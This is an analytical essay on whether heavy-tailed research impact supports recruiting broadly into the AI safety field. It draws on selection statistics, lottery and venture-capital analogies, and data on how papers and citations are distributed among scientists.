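# Heavy-tailed research impact and the case for recruiting broadly into AI safety

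## The argument and what it assumes

Research impact is heavy-tailed when a small fraction of researchers accounts for a large share of what their field achieves. Many people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, believe this is true of their own work, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Some want the field to recruit many newcomers, because a larger intake should include more of the few people who will make most of the progress. Others want to recruit only those few. The researcher Richard Ngo, for instance, has lost interest in recruiting large numbers and tries to reach only the very best. Both sides agree that impact is heavy-tailed, so their disagreement must come from something else.

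### The field and the ways into it

Much of AI safety concerns catastrophic risks from systems more capable than today's. Alignment research, its best-known technical branch, aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities or study their internal workings, and others work on policy and regulation. Field-building means recruiting people into AI safety and training them, funding them or placing them in roles.

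In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes for the field, wrote of "a few thousand researchers". These estimates probably differ partly because the field has grown since 2025 and partly because safety work can be defined more or less strictly.

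Kairos and Constellation describe a common path for aspiring researchers. It starts with BlueDot Impact's online course in the basics of AI safety. Next come ARENA, which teaches engineering skills for alignment research, and SPAR, which matches beginners with mentors for a research project. They then apply to MATS, a prominent research fellowship, and afterwards look for a job as a junior researcher. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work in full-time safety roles, according to 80,000 Hours. More than 20 research fellowships have opened in the past few years. Kairos and Constellation expected them to train between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026, more than the number of people 80,000 Hours counted in the whole field in 2025. About seven fellowships for other kinds of work, such as running programmes or communicating with the public, were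 to train around 300.

Not everyone takes the steps in order. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) collected accounts from people already in the field. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's student AI safety group, met a researcher from Redwood Research at a retreat, went to Redwood through MATS and took time off university to stay there. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research on a personal grant during his doctorate, paused the doctorate, attended MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Bergal chose these accounts herself and warns that they are not a fair sample. In 2023, her team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, also surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers,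 though the team had found some respondents through organisations that do field-building.

Decisions about whom to recruit affect how a lot of money is spent. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million over two years to Kairos alone.

### The argument in steps

The case for a large intake runs as follows.

1. Researchers differ enormously in what they will contribute, so most of the field's progress will come from a few of them.
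2. When people apply, nobody can tell with much confidence who those few will be.
3. Each extra person whom the field takes in is therefore another chance of finding one.
4. Trying out somebody who proves ordinary costs little compared with what an exceptional researcher adds.
5. So the field should take in many people, including many who do not look exceptional, and accept that most of them will contribute little.

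In its field-building review, 80,000 Hours makes the opening claim that talent is often "heavy-tailed", with top performers considerably more productive than their peers. It concludes that the field gains disproportionately when highly skilled people get involved. This falls short of step 5, because it could equally support seeking out only highly skilled people.

The remaining steps of the argument appear mostly on online forums where people in the field debate, usually as a comparison with investing in start-ups. An investor backs many companies, expects most of them to fail and earns the money back on one or two. By analogy, a field that still lacks settled methods should be slow to discourage even its less promising researchers, because one of them may stumble on the idea that everyone else missed.

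The comparison with start-ups is appealing because their returns are so concentrated. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), an informal research review, reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up programme Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. But Y Combinator accepts only about 1% of applicants, and very few of the companies it rejects go on to raise a substantial round of investment, as Todd pointed out in the discussion under the review. Another commenter answered that the low acceptance rate may only mean that many applications are unserious. Either way, Y Combinator funds many companies but rejects nearly all applicants, so the analogy favours a larger intake in AI safety only if the people whom programmes now reject resemble the companies that Y Combinator accepts.

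A separate "multiplier" argument for field-building would work even if all researchers were equally good. Suppose, as Bergal does, that you can spend a little time on research yourself or spend it persuading an equally talented friend to take up research for life. Persuading the friend nearly doubles what you achieve over your career. This argument depends on how easily people change careers. The heavy tail is supposed to add a reason to admit people whose own prospects look modest.

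### Advertising, admitting and funding

"Recruit broadly" can mean three policies. A field can advertise widely, so that anyone who might be suited to the work hears of it and can apply. It can admit many of the applicants to its courses and fellowships. Or it can fund many people for years through salaries or grants. Each policy requires much more money or time per person than the one before. Advertising costs almost nothing per reader, although somebody has to review the applications. A fellowship place requires months of a mentor's time, and long-term funding requires a salary and several years of somebody's career.

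A programme can advertise to many people while admitting and funding very few. For example, a fellowship might attract 6,000 applications, admit the 30 people it likes best and later support five of them. Its advertising would be broad, but its admissions might still satisfy someone who wants only the best. Some real fellowships come close, since they reject almost everyone who applies. Eligibility is often broad too. Most programmes listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a web directory for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, ask for neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) also recommends wide advertising with strict selection to employers in fields where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable.

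Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for the programme's latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people. It keeps the cost of each extra participant low so that it can accept this many. But it then concentrates on the participants who seem most promising, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, its programme for organisers of university groups. It explains in a footnote to its funding announcement that it does this because it assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent".

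Disagreement is sharpest over admission, particularly over the marginal place, which is the next one a programme would add and would go to the best applicant it now rejects. That place may be worth little even if the programme is excellent on average. Kairos and Constellation think that additional researchers now bring the field smaller returns than before, especially outside the top 10% of research talent, even though they run programmes with hundreds of places.

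### Realised and predicted performance

Distinguishing realised from predicted performance helps explain why the same premise can lead to opposite policies. Realised performance is what people turned out to achieve, and predicted performance is what one can expect of them given what is known when choosing them. Daniel and Todd call these "ex-post" and "ex-ante" performance, and either can be more or less heavy-tailed. They suggest measuring how heavy-tailed performance is by the top share, the part of all output that comes from the top 1% (or 10%) of people. The top 1% of workers in less complex jobs, such as cooks and mail carriers, produce between 3% and 3.7% of the total, while the top 1% of companies that Y Combinator has funded hold more than 80% of the value.

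The 2021 article by 80,000 Hours uses a lottery to show how much more unequal realised performance can be than predicted performance. The lottery sells 1,000 tickets and pays a single prize of $1 million. Before the draw, every ticket has an expected value of $1,000, so any 1% of the tickets accounts for 1% of the expected payout. After the draw, the top 1% of tickets has received all the money.

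Now suppose people learn that the winning ticket is one of the 100 green ones. The draw and the prize haven't changed, so realised payouts are as unequal as before. But each green ticket is now worth $10,000 on average and the others are worth nothing, so the top 1% of tickets account for 10% of the expected payout. The best way to buy also changes. In the plain lottery, someone who can get tickets for $500 each should buy as many as possible (setting aside any dislike of risk) and spend no time choosing among them. Once the colour is known, they should buy only green tickets, and it would be worth paying for a tip that narrows the field further.

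The case for a large intake assumes that the researchers who will have the most impact largely can't be identified in advance, while the case for pursuing only the best assumes that they can. Advocates of either can cite the same records of past achievement, because those records describe realised rather than predicted performance. Daniel and Todd argue that if the people with the largest future impact can be identified in advance, outreach should probably be more targeted. Their best guess is that predicted performance is also heavy-tailed in many complex kinds of work, though they call this debatable, and their review left them a little less confident of it than before.

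Unlike lottery tickets, researchers can be assessed before the outcome is known. A mentor who has watched somebody work for three months knows things that were not on the application form. Predictions can improve as people work, so a programme might sensibly admit many people and then support only some of them.

### Four conditions

The argument for admitting many people needs four things to be true together.

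The argument works only if researchers differ greatly in their future impact. If they all contributed about the same, each new recruit would add about as much as the last, and there would be no outliers. The differences must also be in impact itself, which in AI safety means how much the work reduces the risk. Citations, the usual stand-in for impact, may exaggerate these differences. 80,000 Hours observed in 2021 that citations can be heavy-tailed even where scientific ability is not, because researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite.

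The argument assumes that selectors have only weak evidence of who will excel among applicants near the cutoff. Selectors who can easily spot a hopeless application may still be unable to rank the 500th applicant against the 600th. The case for adding places depends on whether a fair number of the people just below the cutoff would have turned out exceptional. If selection already catches nearly all such people, extra places will go to ordinary researchers, however unequal the field's achievements prove to be.

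The case for recruiting broadly requires that trials take little money and time, that they show who is suited to the work, and that people who turn out to be unsuited do little harm. Participants also give up whatever they would otherwise have done with their time. In its field-building review, 80,000 Hours says that recruits may do a bad job or alienate possible allies, and that a poor introduction may put off the most capable people, who often have high standards and good alternatives. It considers such outcomes much rarer than good ones. Some critics think the field has done more harm than good so far, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding its development. A reader of Kairos's announcement raised a related worry, that programmes may train people who go on to make AI systems more powerful.

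Finally, the field needs enough mentors and jobs to develop the people it finds. According to 80,000 Hours, it has many early-career people and few experienced managers. Some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. An exceptional newcomer may therefore find a job easily once their ability is clear. But the number of mentors limits how many people can develop if their ability would show only after a year or two of good supervision, and admitting more people leaves each with less of a mentor's time.

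## What probability theory says about recruiting more people

Recruiting ten times as many people at random might make a field's best researcher an eighth better or more than three times as good, depending on the tail of the distribution, the part that describes rare and very high values. Programmes don't recruit at random, however, so the gain also depends on how well they can rank applicants. It also matters whether progress comes mainly from the best researcher or from everyone's work combined.

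### Normal, log-normal and power-law tails

The normal distribution, or bell curve, arises when many small, independent influences add up. Adult height roughly follows it. Most values lie near the average, and higher values become rare very quickly. One person in 44 is more than two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, one in 740 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four.

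Research output follows a log-normal distribution when the influences on it multiply. The logarithm of output then follows a bell curve, while output itself has a long upper tail. Suppose research has eight stages and one researcher is 20% better than another at each. If these advantages multiply, the better researcher produces 4.3 times as much.

Under a power law, the number of people above a given level falls as a fixed power of that level. With a tail exponent of 2, doubling the level cuts the number of people above it to a quarter, however high you start. According to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of the mathematics, few real quantities follow a power law across their whole range, but many seem to follow one above some minimum.

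Daniel and Todd illustrate the difference with people entering a room one at a time. Each new tallest person is likely to be a centimetre or two taller than the last, but each new richest person may have several times as much money as the last. The first billionaire to walk in may well own more than everyone else in the room combined.

For a log-normal distribution, the top share has a simple formula:

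top share = 1 − Φ(z − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output, z is the cut-off in standard deviations (2.33 for the top 1%), and Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x. Without σ, the formula would give the top group's share of people, since 1 − Φ(2.33) is 1%. Measuring their share of output instead gives more weight to people who produce more. For a log-normal distribution, this weighting moves the bell curve of logarithms up by σ standard deviations, so more of it lies above the cut-off. *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014) derives an equivalent formula for the share held by the poorest.

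| σ | Output at the top-1% cut-off, as a multiple of the median | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.2% | 39% |
| 2 | 105 | 37% | 76% |

With a small σ, a log-normal is almost a bell curve. A bell curve whose standard deviation is 10% of its average gives the top 1% a 1.3% share of the total, the same as a log-normal with σ = 0.1. So anyone who argues that research output must be heavy-tailed because it depends on many factors that multiply also has to show that those factors vary a lot between people. Daniel and Todd call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of an exponential distribution, a common benchmark, and every log-normal meets this test far enough out. But the top 1% of an exponential distribution hold 5.6% of the total, and a log-normal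 matches that only once σ reaches about 0.74.

Daniel and Todd's figures for ordinary jobs are probably about twice as high as they should be. They estimate that the top 1% of mail carriers produce 3% of output and the top 1% of cooks 3.7%, based on bell curves with standard deviations of 19% and 32% of the average. Those curves actually give 1.5% and 1.8%. The correction widens the gap between ordinary work and science. Daniel and Todd remarked that the 3.7% for cooks was close to the 4% of papers that the most prolific 1% of career scientists write, but the corrected figure is less than half of that 4%.

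For a power law with tail exponent a, the top fraction p of people holds p^(1 − 1/a) of the total. An exponent of 2 gives the top 1% a share of 10%, close to the log-normal's 9.2% at σ = 1. Further out the two separate. The top 0.01% hold 1% of the total under the power law and 0.33% under the log-normal. (*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses exponents that are higher by one, because it describes how many cases lie at each level rather than above it.)

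Data seldom show which of the two is right, because the distributions differ most where there are fewest observations. Daniel and Todd describe a reanalysis by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) of 24 data sets that earlier papers had presented as power laws. Only one clearly fitted a power law better than every alternative. Even when a power law is assumed, small errors in its exponent matter. Two standard software packages estimated exponents of 2.08 and 2.20 (in the higher convention) for the number of weeks authors spent on the *New York Times* bestseller list. The first implies that the top 1% of authors had 71% of the weeks, and the second implies 46%.

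### The best of 100 and the best of 1,000

Suppose a field recruits 100 people at random from some population, and then 1,000. Under a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean (*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*), and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that approximates both figures: (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, where n is the number of people.

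The table shows the effect on output, as a multiple of the median person's. The bell-curve figures use the spread that Daniel and Todd report for cooks.

| Distribution of output | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 32% of the average | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.13 times |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.16 times |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 14 | 27 | 2.0 times |
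| Power law, tail exponent 2 | 13 | 40 | 3.2 times |

The best of 1,000 people is roughly a one-in-1,000 person, so the gain from recruiting ten times as many people depends on how much better someone ten times rarer is. On a bell curve, that difference is small and keeps shrinking. The expected best of n people can't exceed √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Growing from 100 to 1,000 recruits raises it by 0.7 of a standard deviation, and growing from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 0.6. Under a log-normal with σ = 1, the first of those steps doubles the best person's output and the second multiplies it by another 1.8. Under a power law, someone ten times rarer is always better by the same factor, which is the square root of 10 when the exponent is 2.

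The expected value of the best draw from a power law therefore "grows very rapidly" with the number of draws, according to *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026). The paper also considers power laws with a maximum value. Individual research output presumably has a maximum too, and a field whose best people are already near it would gain little from further draws.

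The same rule applies when an organisation picks several winners. If it searches k times as many candidates, the average value of a fixed number of winners grows by a factor of k to the power 1/a. *Economies of Extremes* (de Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014) uses 11 years of records from a European venture-capital firm that received 3,631 proposals, evaluated about 700 closely and invested in 35. The firm passed over another 66 that looked interesting because its staff had no time to evaluate them. The paper's estimate of the tail, based on companies' stock-market flotations, corresponds to a = 2.5. With that tail, evaluating the 66 proposals would have made the portfolio 3.5% more valuable, or about $5 million on an average fund of $151 million. That would more than cover the extra staff, though with a thin tail the gain might not have covered them.

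De Treville and colleagues suggest that organisations could also use the calculation in hiring. But in their example the firm would evaluate more proposals and still invest in only 35. For AI safety, this supports advertising widely and assessing candidates carefully, but it doesn't by itself support offering more fellowships. The calculation also assumes that the extra candidates are as good as the earlier ones. That may be true of the 66 proposals, since the firm missed them for lack of time. But a programme that adds places gives them to people it has already ranked lower.

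### When programmes rank their applicants

A hypothetical programme has 3,000 applicants, of whom 30 are in the top 1% of the pool by ability. It scores everyone and admits the highest scorers. Ability and score are both normally distributed, and their correlation is the programme's validity. Taylor and Russell published the standard method for such problems in 1939, and *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* sets it out. To find the probability that an admitted applicant is in the top 1%, the method divides the probability that an applicant is both in the top 1% and above the cut-off by the probability of being above the cut-off. The result depends only on applicants' ranks, so it is the same whether impact is normal, log-normal or power-law, provided impact rises with ability.

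| Where the 30 ablest applicants end up | Validity 0 | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.6 | Validity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 places | 1 | 4.2 | 11.6 | 30 |
| Next 200 places | 2 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Rejected | 27 | 20.8 | 10.5 | 0 |

With a validity of 0.3, a programme that grows from 100 places to 300 admits about nine of the 30 instead of about four. It admits one of them per 24 places in the first 100 and one per 40 in the added 200. With a validity of 0.6, the total rises from about 12 to 19 or 20, and the rate falls from one in nine for the first 100 places to one in 25 for the added ones. An expansion that compares well with the programme's average at the lower validity compares much worse at the higher one.

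In absolute terms, though, more of the extra places go to exceptional people at validity 0.6 than at 0.3. Only two of the extra 200 places would go to exceptional people if the programme chose by lottery, and none would if it selected perfectly, because it would already have admitted them all. The case for more places is therefore strongest when selectors are accurate enough to rank the most able applicants near the cut-off but not accurate enough to put them all above it.

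The last place added is worth less than the average of the 200. The person ranked 300th has a 2.1% chance of being among the 30 most able applicants at validity 0.3 and a 2.6% chance at 0.6, compared with 1% for a random applicant. Validity makes little difference here, although it makes a large difference for the first 100 places.

The programme could instead spend the effort on advertising. Suppose it keeps 100 places but attracts 6,000 applicants of the same quality, 60 of them in the top 1%. At validity 0.3 it admits 5.0 such people instead of 4.2. At validity 0.6 it admits 15.6 instead of 11.6. A wider pool can therefore help a lot without extra places, but only if the judges can pick out the able people among the new applicants. In practice advertising may attract weaker applicants, which would reduce the gain.

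A similar formula gives the share of output produced by the people with the top 1% of predicted scores. If output is log-normal and validity is r, that share is 1 − Φ(2.33 − rσ), so imperfect prediction shrinks the effective spread from σ to rσ. With σ = 1, the 1% who produce the most account for 9.2% of all output, but the highest-scoring 1% account for only 4.2% at validity 0.6 and 2.1% at validity 0.3.

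Predicted performance can have a thin tail, as in the lottery, even when selectors know something useful. In an example from Daniel and Todd, performance equals intelligence multiplied by luck, where intelligence follows a bell curve and only luck is log-normal. If selectors know each person's intelligence, their best prediction is that intelligence multiplied by average luck, so the predictions also follow a bell curve.

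Low validity also doesn't prove that selection failed. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows that with 20 candidates and a correlation of 0.25, the top scorer is also the best person 11% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. With 100 candidates, the correlation has to be about 0.91 for that chance to reach 50%. Even at a programme that chooses well, the field's best researcher will usually not have had the highest application score.

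Programmes can easily underestimate the validity of their application scores because of range restriction. A programme normally learns how its fellows turned out but hears much less about the people it rejected. Its fellows all had high scores, so their scores differ little and predict less. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics text, measures this narrowing with the "u-ratio", which compares the spread of scores among admitted people with the spread among all applicants. In its example, the 300 admitted people's scores vary only 41% as much as all applicants' scores. A validity of 0.6 among applicants then appears as a correlation of 0.29 among fellows, and a validity of 0.3 appears as 0.13. A programme that finds almost no link between its fellows' application scores and their later success might conclude that the scores are useless and that it should admit far more people,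 even though the same scores could have been effective at screening out weak applicants.

### Whether the best, the total or the weakest step matters

If a field's progress depends entirely on its single best researcher, the programme succeeds only if it admits the ablest of the 3,000. At validity 0.3, the chance of that is about 21% with 100 places and 41% with 300. At validity 0.6, the chances are about 64% and 85%. In both cases the 200 extra places raise the chance by about 20 percentage points. On this assumption, the other 299 people add nothing to the field's progress, and admitting them helps only by making it more likely that the best researcher is included.

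If progress is instead the sum of everyone's contributions, a recruit adds his or her own expected output, whatever the tail looks like. A heavy tail still matters because it pulls the average above the median. In a log-normal distribution with σ = 1, the average is 1.65 times the median, so a programme that judged new places by how a typical fellow had done would undervalue them.

Additional places also keep more of their value when everyone's output is summed than when only people in the top 1% count. With σ = 1 and validity 0.3, the first 100 people admitted produce on average 1.9 times as much as a random applicant, and the next 200 produce 1.5 times as much, so each added place is worth 80% as much as one of the first 100. With validity 0.6, the averages are 3.3 and 2.1 times, and each added place is worth 64% as much. If only people in the top 1% count, each added place is worth 60%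 as much with validity 0.3 and 34% with validity 0.6.

Heavy tails make such totals hard to judge from a few years' results. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that sums of log-normal quantities behave much like a bell curve when σ is low but stay log-normal when σ is high. With a low σ, a programme's cohorts would all achieve roughly the same amount, whereas with a high σ, one cohort could seem a waste of money and the next a great success even if admissions were equally good.

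A third possibility is that progress depends on the weakest step. Daniel and Todd describe Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, in which production takes many steps and a failure at any one of them makes the product worthless. The theory is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a project has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the project succeeds 35% of the time. Improving every step to 95% raises the project's chance of success to 60%, while an outstanding researcher who makes one step certain to succeed raises it only to 39%.

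More recruits help in this case only if they improve the step that limits everyone. For AI safety, that may be mentoring or management, which are already in short supply. Another hundred junior researchers would do little for either, at least for some years. New people can even lower a project's chances of success if they add steps to it. An eleventh step with a 90% success rate lowers those chances from 35% to 31%. Kremer's theory also predicts that the most able people will gather in the same few organisations, because a strong colleague is worth most where everyone else is strong too.

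Daniel and Todd also suggest that in a young field without settled questions or methods, such as some areas of AI safety, someone might have to exceed a threshold of ability to have any impact at all. If the threshold lay at the top 1% of applicants, people just below it would add nothing to the total either, and the marginal place's only value would come from the 2.1% and 2.6% chances for the person ranked 300th.

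### Recruits who do harm

All these models assume that a recruit's output can't be negative. If it can, even the top 1%'s share of total output stops being meaningful. Harms cancel benefits and push the total towards zero, so the top 1% can appear to produce several times the total.

Harm may be as heavy-tailed as benefit. Daniel and Todd cite Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), who argue that heavy tails of negative impact should be common. They also mention two kinds of data in which losses have a tail. Large falls in financial markets look much like large rises, and some of about 370 American social policies in one collection did considerable net harm. They found little such data on individuals, since most measures of performance, such as papers and citations, can't go below zero.

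If harm and benefit have tails of the same shape, recruiting more people at random makes the worst outcome grow as fast as the best. With an exponent of 2, the most harmful of 1,000 people does 3.2 times as much damage as the most harmful of 100. Whether the field should still grow depends on the average impact of the people it adds, which may be small near the cut-off. Suppose one recruit in 100 does as much harm as an exceptional researcher does good, and application scores don't reveal who it will be. At a validity of 0.3, the marginal place has a 2.1% chance of going to an exceptional person, so harm would cancel nearly half of its value. If two recruits in 100 did such harm, it would cancel almost all of that value.

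Recruiting more people looks worse if a single mistake could undo much of what a field has achieved. If each recruit has a one-in-500 chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 100 recruits and 86% with 1,000. Even a large number of good researchers doesn't help much if their work can be lost this way. These figures are invented. The risk matters most for roles in which one person can do lasting damage, and participants in a short course have few opportunities to do that.

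### Cheap trials before long commitments

Programmes can limit cost and harm by trying people out before committing to them. The venture-capital firm worked this way. A quick screening removed about four fifths of the proposals, a closer evaluation removed most of the rest, and only the remaining 35 received large sums.

Suppose the programme with 3,000 applicants can support only 30 people for the long term. If it chooses them directly from application scores with a validity of 0.3, about 1.7 of the 30 will be among the most able. Suppose it instead gives 100 people a three-month trial, which yields a new score with a validity of 0.6, and keeps the 30 who score highest on it. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, about 3.4 of the 30 will be among the most able. With 300 trial places the number is about 4.8, nearly three times as many as with direct selection, for the same number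 of long-term posts.

The first 100 trials add 1.7 exceptional people to the final group, and the next 200 add 1.4, so the second expansion brings less per trial. A programme that can run a trial for a small fraction of the cost of a long-term post should probably still run the extra 200, but one whose trials take up a senior researcher's time for months may prefer to stop at 100. The gain also depends entirely on the trial being more informative than the application. If mentors learned nothing new from three months of work, they would choose the same people they would have chosen from the applications, only later.

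The best number of people to try depends on how heavy the tail is as well as on the cost of each trial. De Treville and her colleagues cite a result by Dahan and Mendelson (2001) about how many product ideas a company should test when it will use only the best. With a thin tail, the best number of tests is b/c, where c is the cost of one test and b measures how widely the ideas differ in value. If the cost halves, the company should run twice as many tests and spend the same in total. With a power-law tail and an exponent of 2, the best number is about 0.79 (b/c)², so halving the cost justifies four times as many tests and doubles total spending. Heavy tails and cheap trials together therefore make a much stronger case for trying many people than either does alone.

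The result assumes that tests correctly identify the best idea. It also leaves out participants' costs, so a programme that counts only its own will run too many trials.

### Tails that come from luck

If researchers' success were pure luck, more attempts would still help, because the best of 1,000 projects would be better than the best of 100. But it wouldn't matter who carried them out. A hundred people with ten projects each would do as well as 1,000 people with one each.

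The field could then get its extra attempts from the researchers it already has, by paying for assistants or computing so that they finish more projects, or by persuading them to stay longer. On cost alone, new recruits would be the better choice only where they cost less per project, including their training and their mentors' time. Ten projects by ten recruits may also amount to far more independent attempts than ten by one researcher, because one person's projects tend to share the same assumptions and can all fail for the same reason.

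If ability accounts for all the differences, extra projects by the same person are all equally good, and only new people can raise the best result. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between. If project quality is log-normal with σ = 1, and half of the variance comes from lasting ability and half from luck, the best project from 100 people with ten projects each is, on average, within about a tenth of the best from 1,000 people with one each. New people become much more valuable than further projects by the current ones only if lasting ability accounts for most of the spread. In the career model that calls this lasting factor Q, the choice between new people and more projects therefore depends on how widely Q varies between scientists compared with luck.

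## How unequally papers and citations are spread among scientists

Most of the evidence that research impact is heavy-tailed comes from counts of papers and citations. A minority of scientists accounts for a large part of both, but estimates of the top 1%'s share range from about 4% to more than 20%. The estimates differ in which scientists the researchers counted and how they divided credit among co-authors.

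### Papers per author

In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of several thousand chemists and physicists to determine "the part which men of different calibre contribute to the progress of science" (quoted in Kwiek and Roszka, 2026, *Top performers and top journals*). He found that the number of authors with a given number of papers falls roughly with the square of that number. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten.

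Taken literally, Lotka's law predicts too many extremely prolific authors. The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers, and *The science of career* presents him as exceptional. *Productivity of a scientist* describes a data set of more than 53 million authors. If Lotka's law held at every level of output, about 22,000 of them would have written at least as many papers as Erdős. The law probably describes ordinary authors better than the most prolific ones.

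In 1957, William Shockley published counts of papers and patents for the staff of Bell Laboratories, other large laboratories and university departments. Output followed a log-normal distribution, according to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an essay by an ecologist. Zener (1968) went back to the data in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* and reported that, in a typical laboratory, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote much of the total.

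One of Shockley's explanations was that a paper has to clear eight hurdles. Its author must find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If a scientist's output is proportional to the product of their chances of clearing each hurdle, someone whose chances are 50% higher at all eight publishes about 26 times as much, and someone who is hopeless at one publishes almost nothing, however good their ideas are. A commenter on the essay pointed out that collaborators can cover for each other's weak steps, so this applies less strictly to teams.

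Shockley also concluded that managers should hire from the extreme tail and pay what it takes, because the best researcher in a laboratory might produce ten times as much as the average one but earn 50% to 100% more. This is an early version of the case for pursuing only the best. It works for people whose output is already on record, but few applicants to a first fellowship have such a record.

Kwiek and Roszka's 2026 paper uses a much larger sample, covering 144,314 Polish scientists and 30 years of articles. An earlier study of theirs found that the top 1% of Polish scientists wrote about 10% of the country's output and the top 10% wrote about half, and that these shares had not changed in three decades. Kwiek had also found that the top 10% wrote about half of the output in 11 European countries. Output is less concentrated among computer science professors, where the most productive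 20% or so write half of the papers, according to Newswise. But universities have already selected these people for research jobs, and a count of professors leaves out everyone who published once and left.

### Citations per author

Citations are more concentrated than papers. Nielsen and Andersen analysed 26 million articles in the natural, health and agricultural sciences and found that the most-cited 1% of authors received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015 (Times Higher Education, *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing*, 2021). *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026) uses Google Scholar data and finds that the top 10% of a university's scientists receive about 65% of its citations and the bottom half about 3%.

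Citations are also very unequal within a single career. The same paper finds that the top 10% of a leading scientist's articles collect about 70% of that scientist's citations. *Statistical regularities in the rank-citation profile of scientists* (Petersen, Stanley and Succi, 2011) averages the records of 100 prominent physicists and finds that a paper's citations are almost inversely proportional to its rank, so the top paper has about eight times as many as the tenth. Differences between people can't explain this part of the inequality, because the papers being compared are by the same person.

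Daniel and Todd collected top shares from several fields, which put science between ordinary jobs and start-ups.

| Group and measure | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Companies funded by Y Combinator, by value | over 80% |
| Citations of papers in *Nature*, divided among co-authors, for authors with roughly above-average totals | 26% |
| Citations of scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
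| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 3.7% (1.8% when recalculated, as explained earlier) |

The two figures for long careers come from a fitted model, not directly from data. Sinatra and colleagues (2016) fitted log-normal distributions to the records of 2,887 physicists, a sample in which the top 1% is only 29 people. Each physicist had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in all and at least one every five years. Daniel and Todd calculated the share of papers from the fitted distribution. For citations, they simulated 100 groups of a million scientists each, using the career model that contains the factor Q.

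The 4% for papers corresponds to a σ of about 0.58 under the top-share formula. Eight independent hurdles of Shockley's kind would produce that much inequality if people's chances of clearing each one had a standard deviation of only about 20%, so no one would need to be a prodigy.

Sinatra and colleagues' 7.2% for citations corresponds to a σ of 0.87, and Nielsen and Andersen's 21% to about 1.5. Sinatra and colleagues counted only physicists with long careers, while Nielsen and Andersen covered many sciences. Neither study includes people who wrote one paper and stopped. Many people who enter AI safety programmes will leave research after a project or two, and counting such people would probably make the top 1%'s share larger. But part of that inequality would then reflect who stays in research, which a field can change by offering more jobs.

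### Log-normal or power law

Lotka described a power law and Shockley a log-normal distribution, and it's often impossible to tell from the data which is right. Under a power law, a graph of the number of people above each level of output is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Under a log-normal, the line bends downwards, but so gradually that it can look straight where there are many observations. This helps explain why Clauset and colleagues could clearly confirm only one of the 24 supposed power laws they re-examined.

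*Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on work that takes many steps, says that people who fit power laws don't always compare them carefully with log-normals. Sinatra and colleagues used a log-normal model but, as Daniel and Todd point out, never tested it against other heavy-tailed distributions. Their data are therefore weak evidence about scientists rarer than those in the sample.

The choice between a power law and a log-normal matters little for describing people already in the data, but it can matter a great deal for predicting the output of rarer people. Suppose someone knew only that the top 10% of Polish scientists wrote half of the country's papers. A power law that matched this figure would give the top 1% a quarter of all papers, and a log-normal would give them 15%. They actually wrote about 10%. For the top 0.01%, the power law would predict 6% and the log-normal 0.7%.

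Under Lotka's law, the share of papers written by the top 1% of authors also depends on the maximum number of papers one person can write. If the maximum is 100, the top 1% write 19% of all papers, and if it is 1,000, they write 38%.

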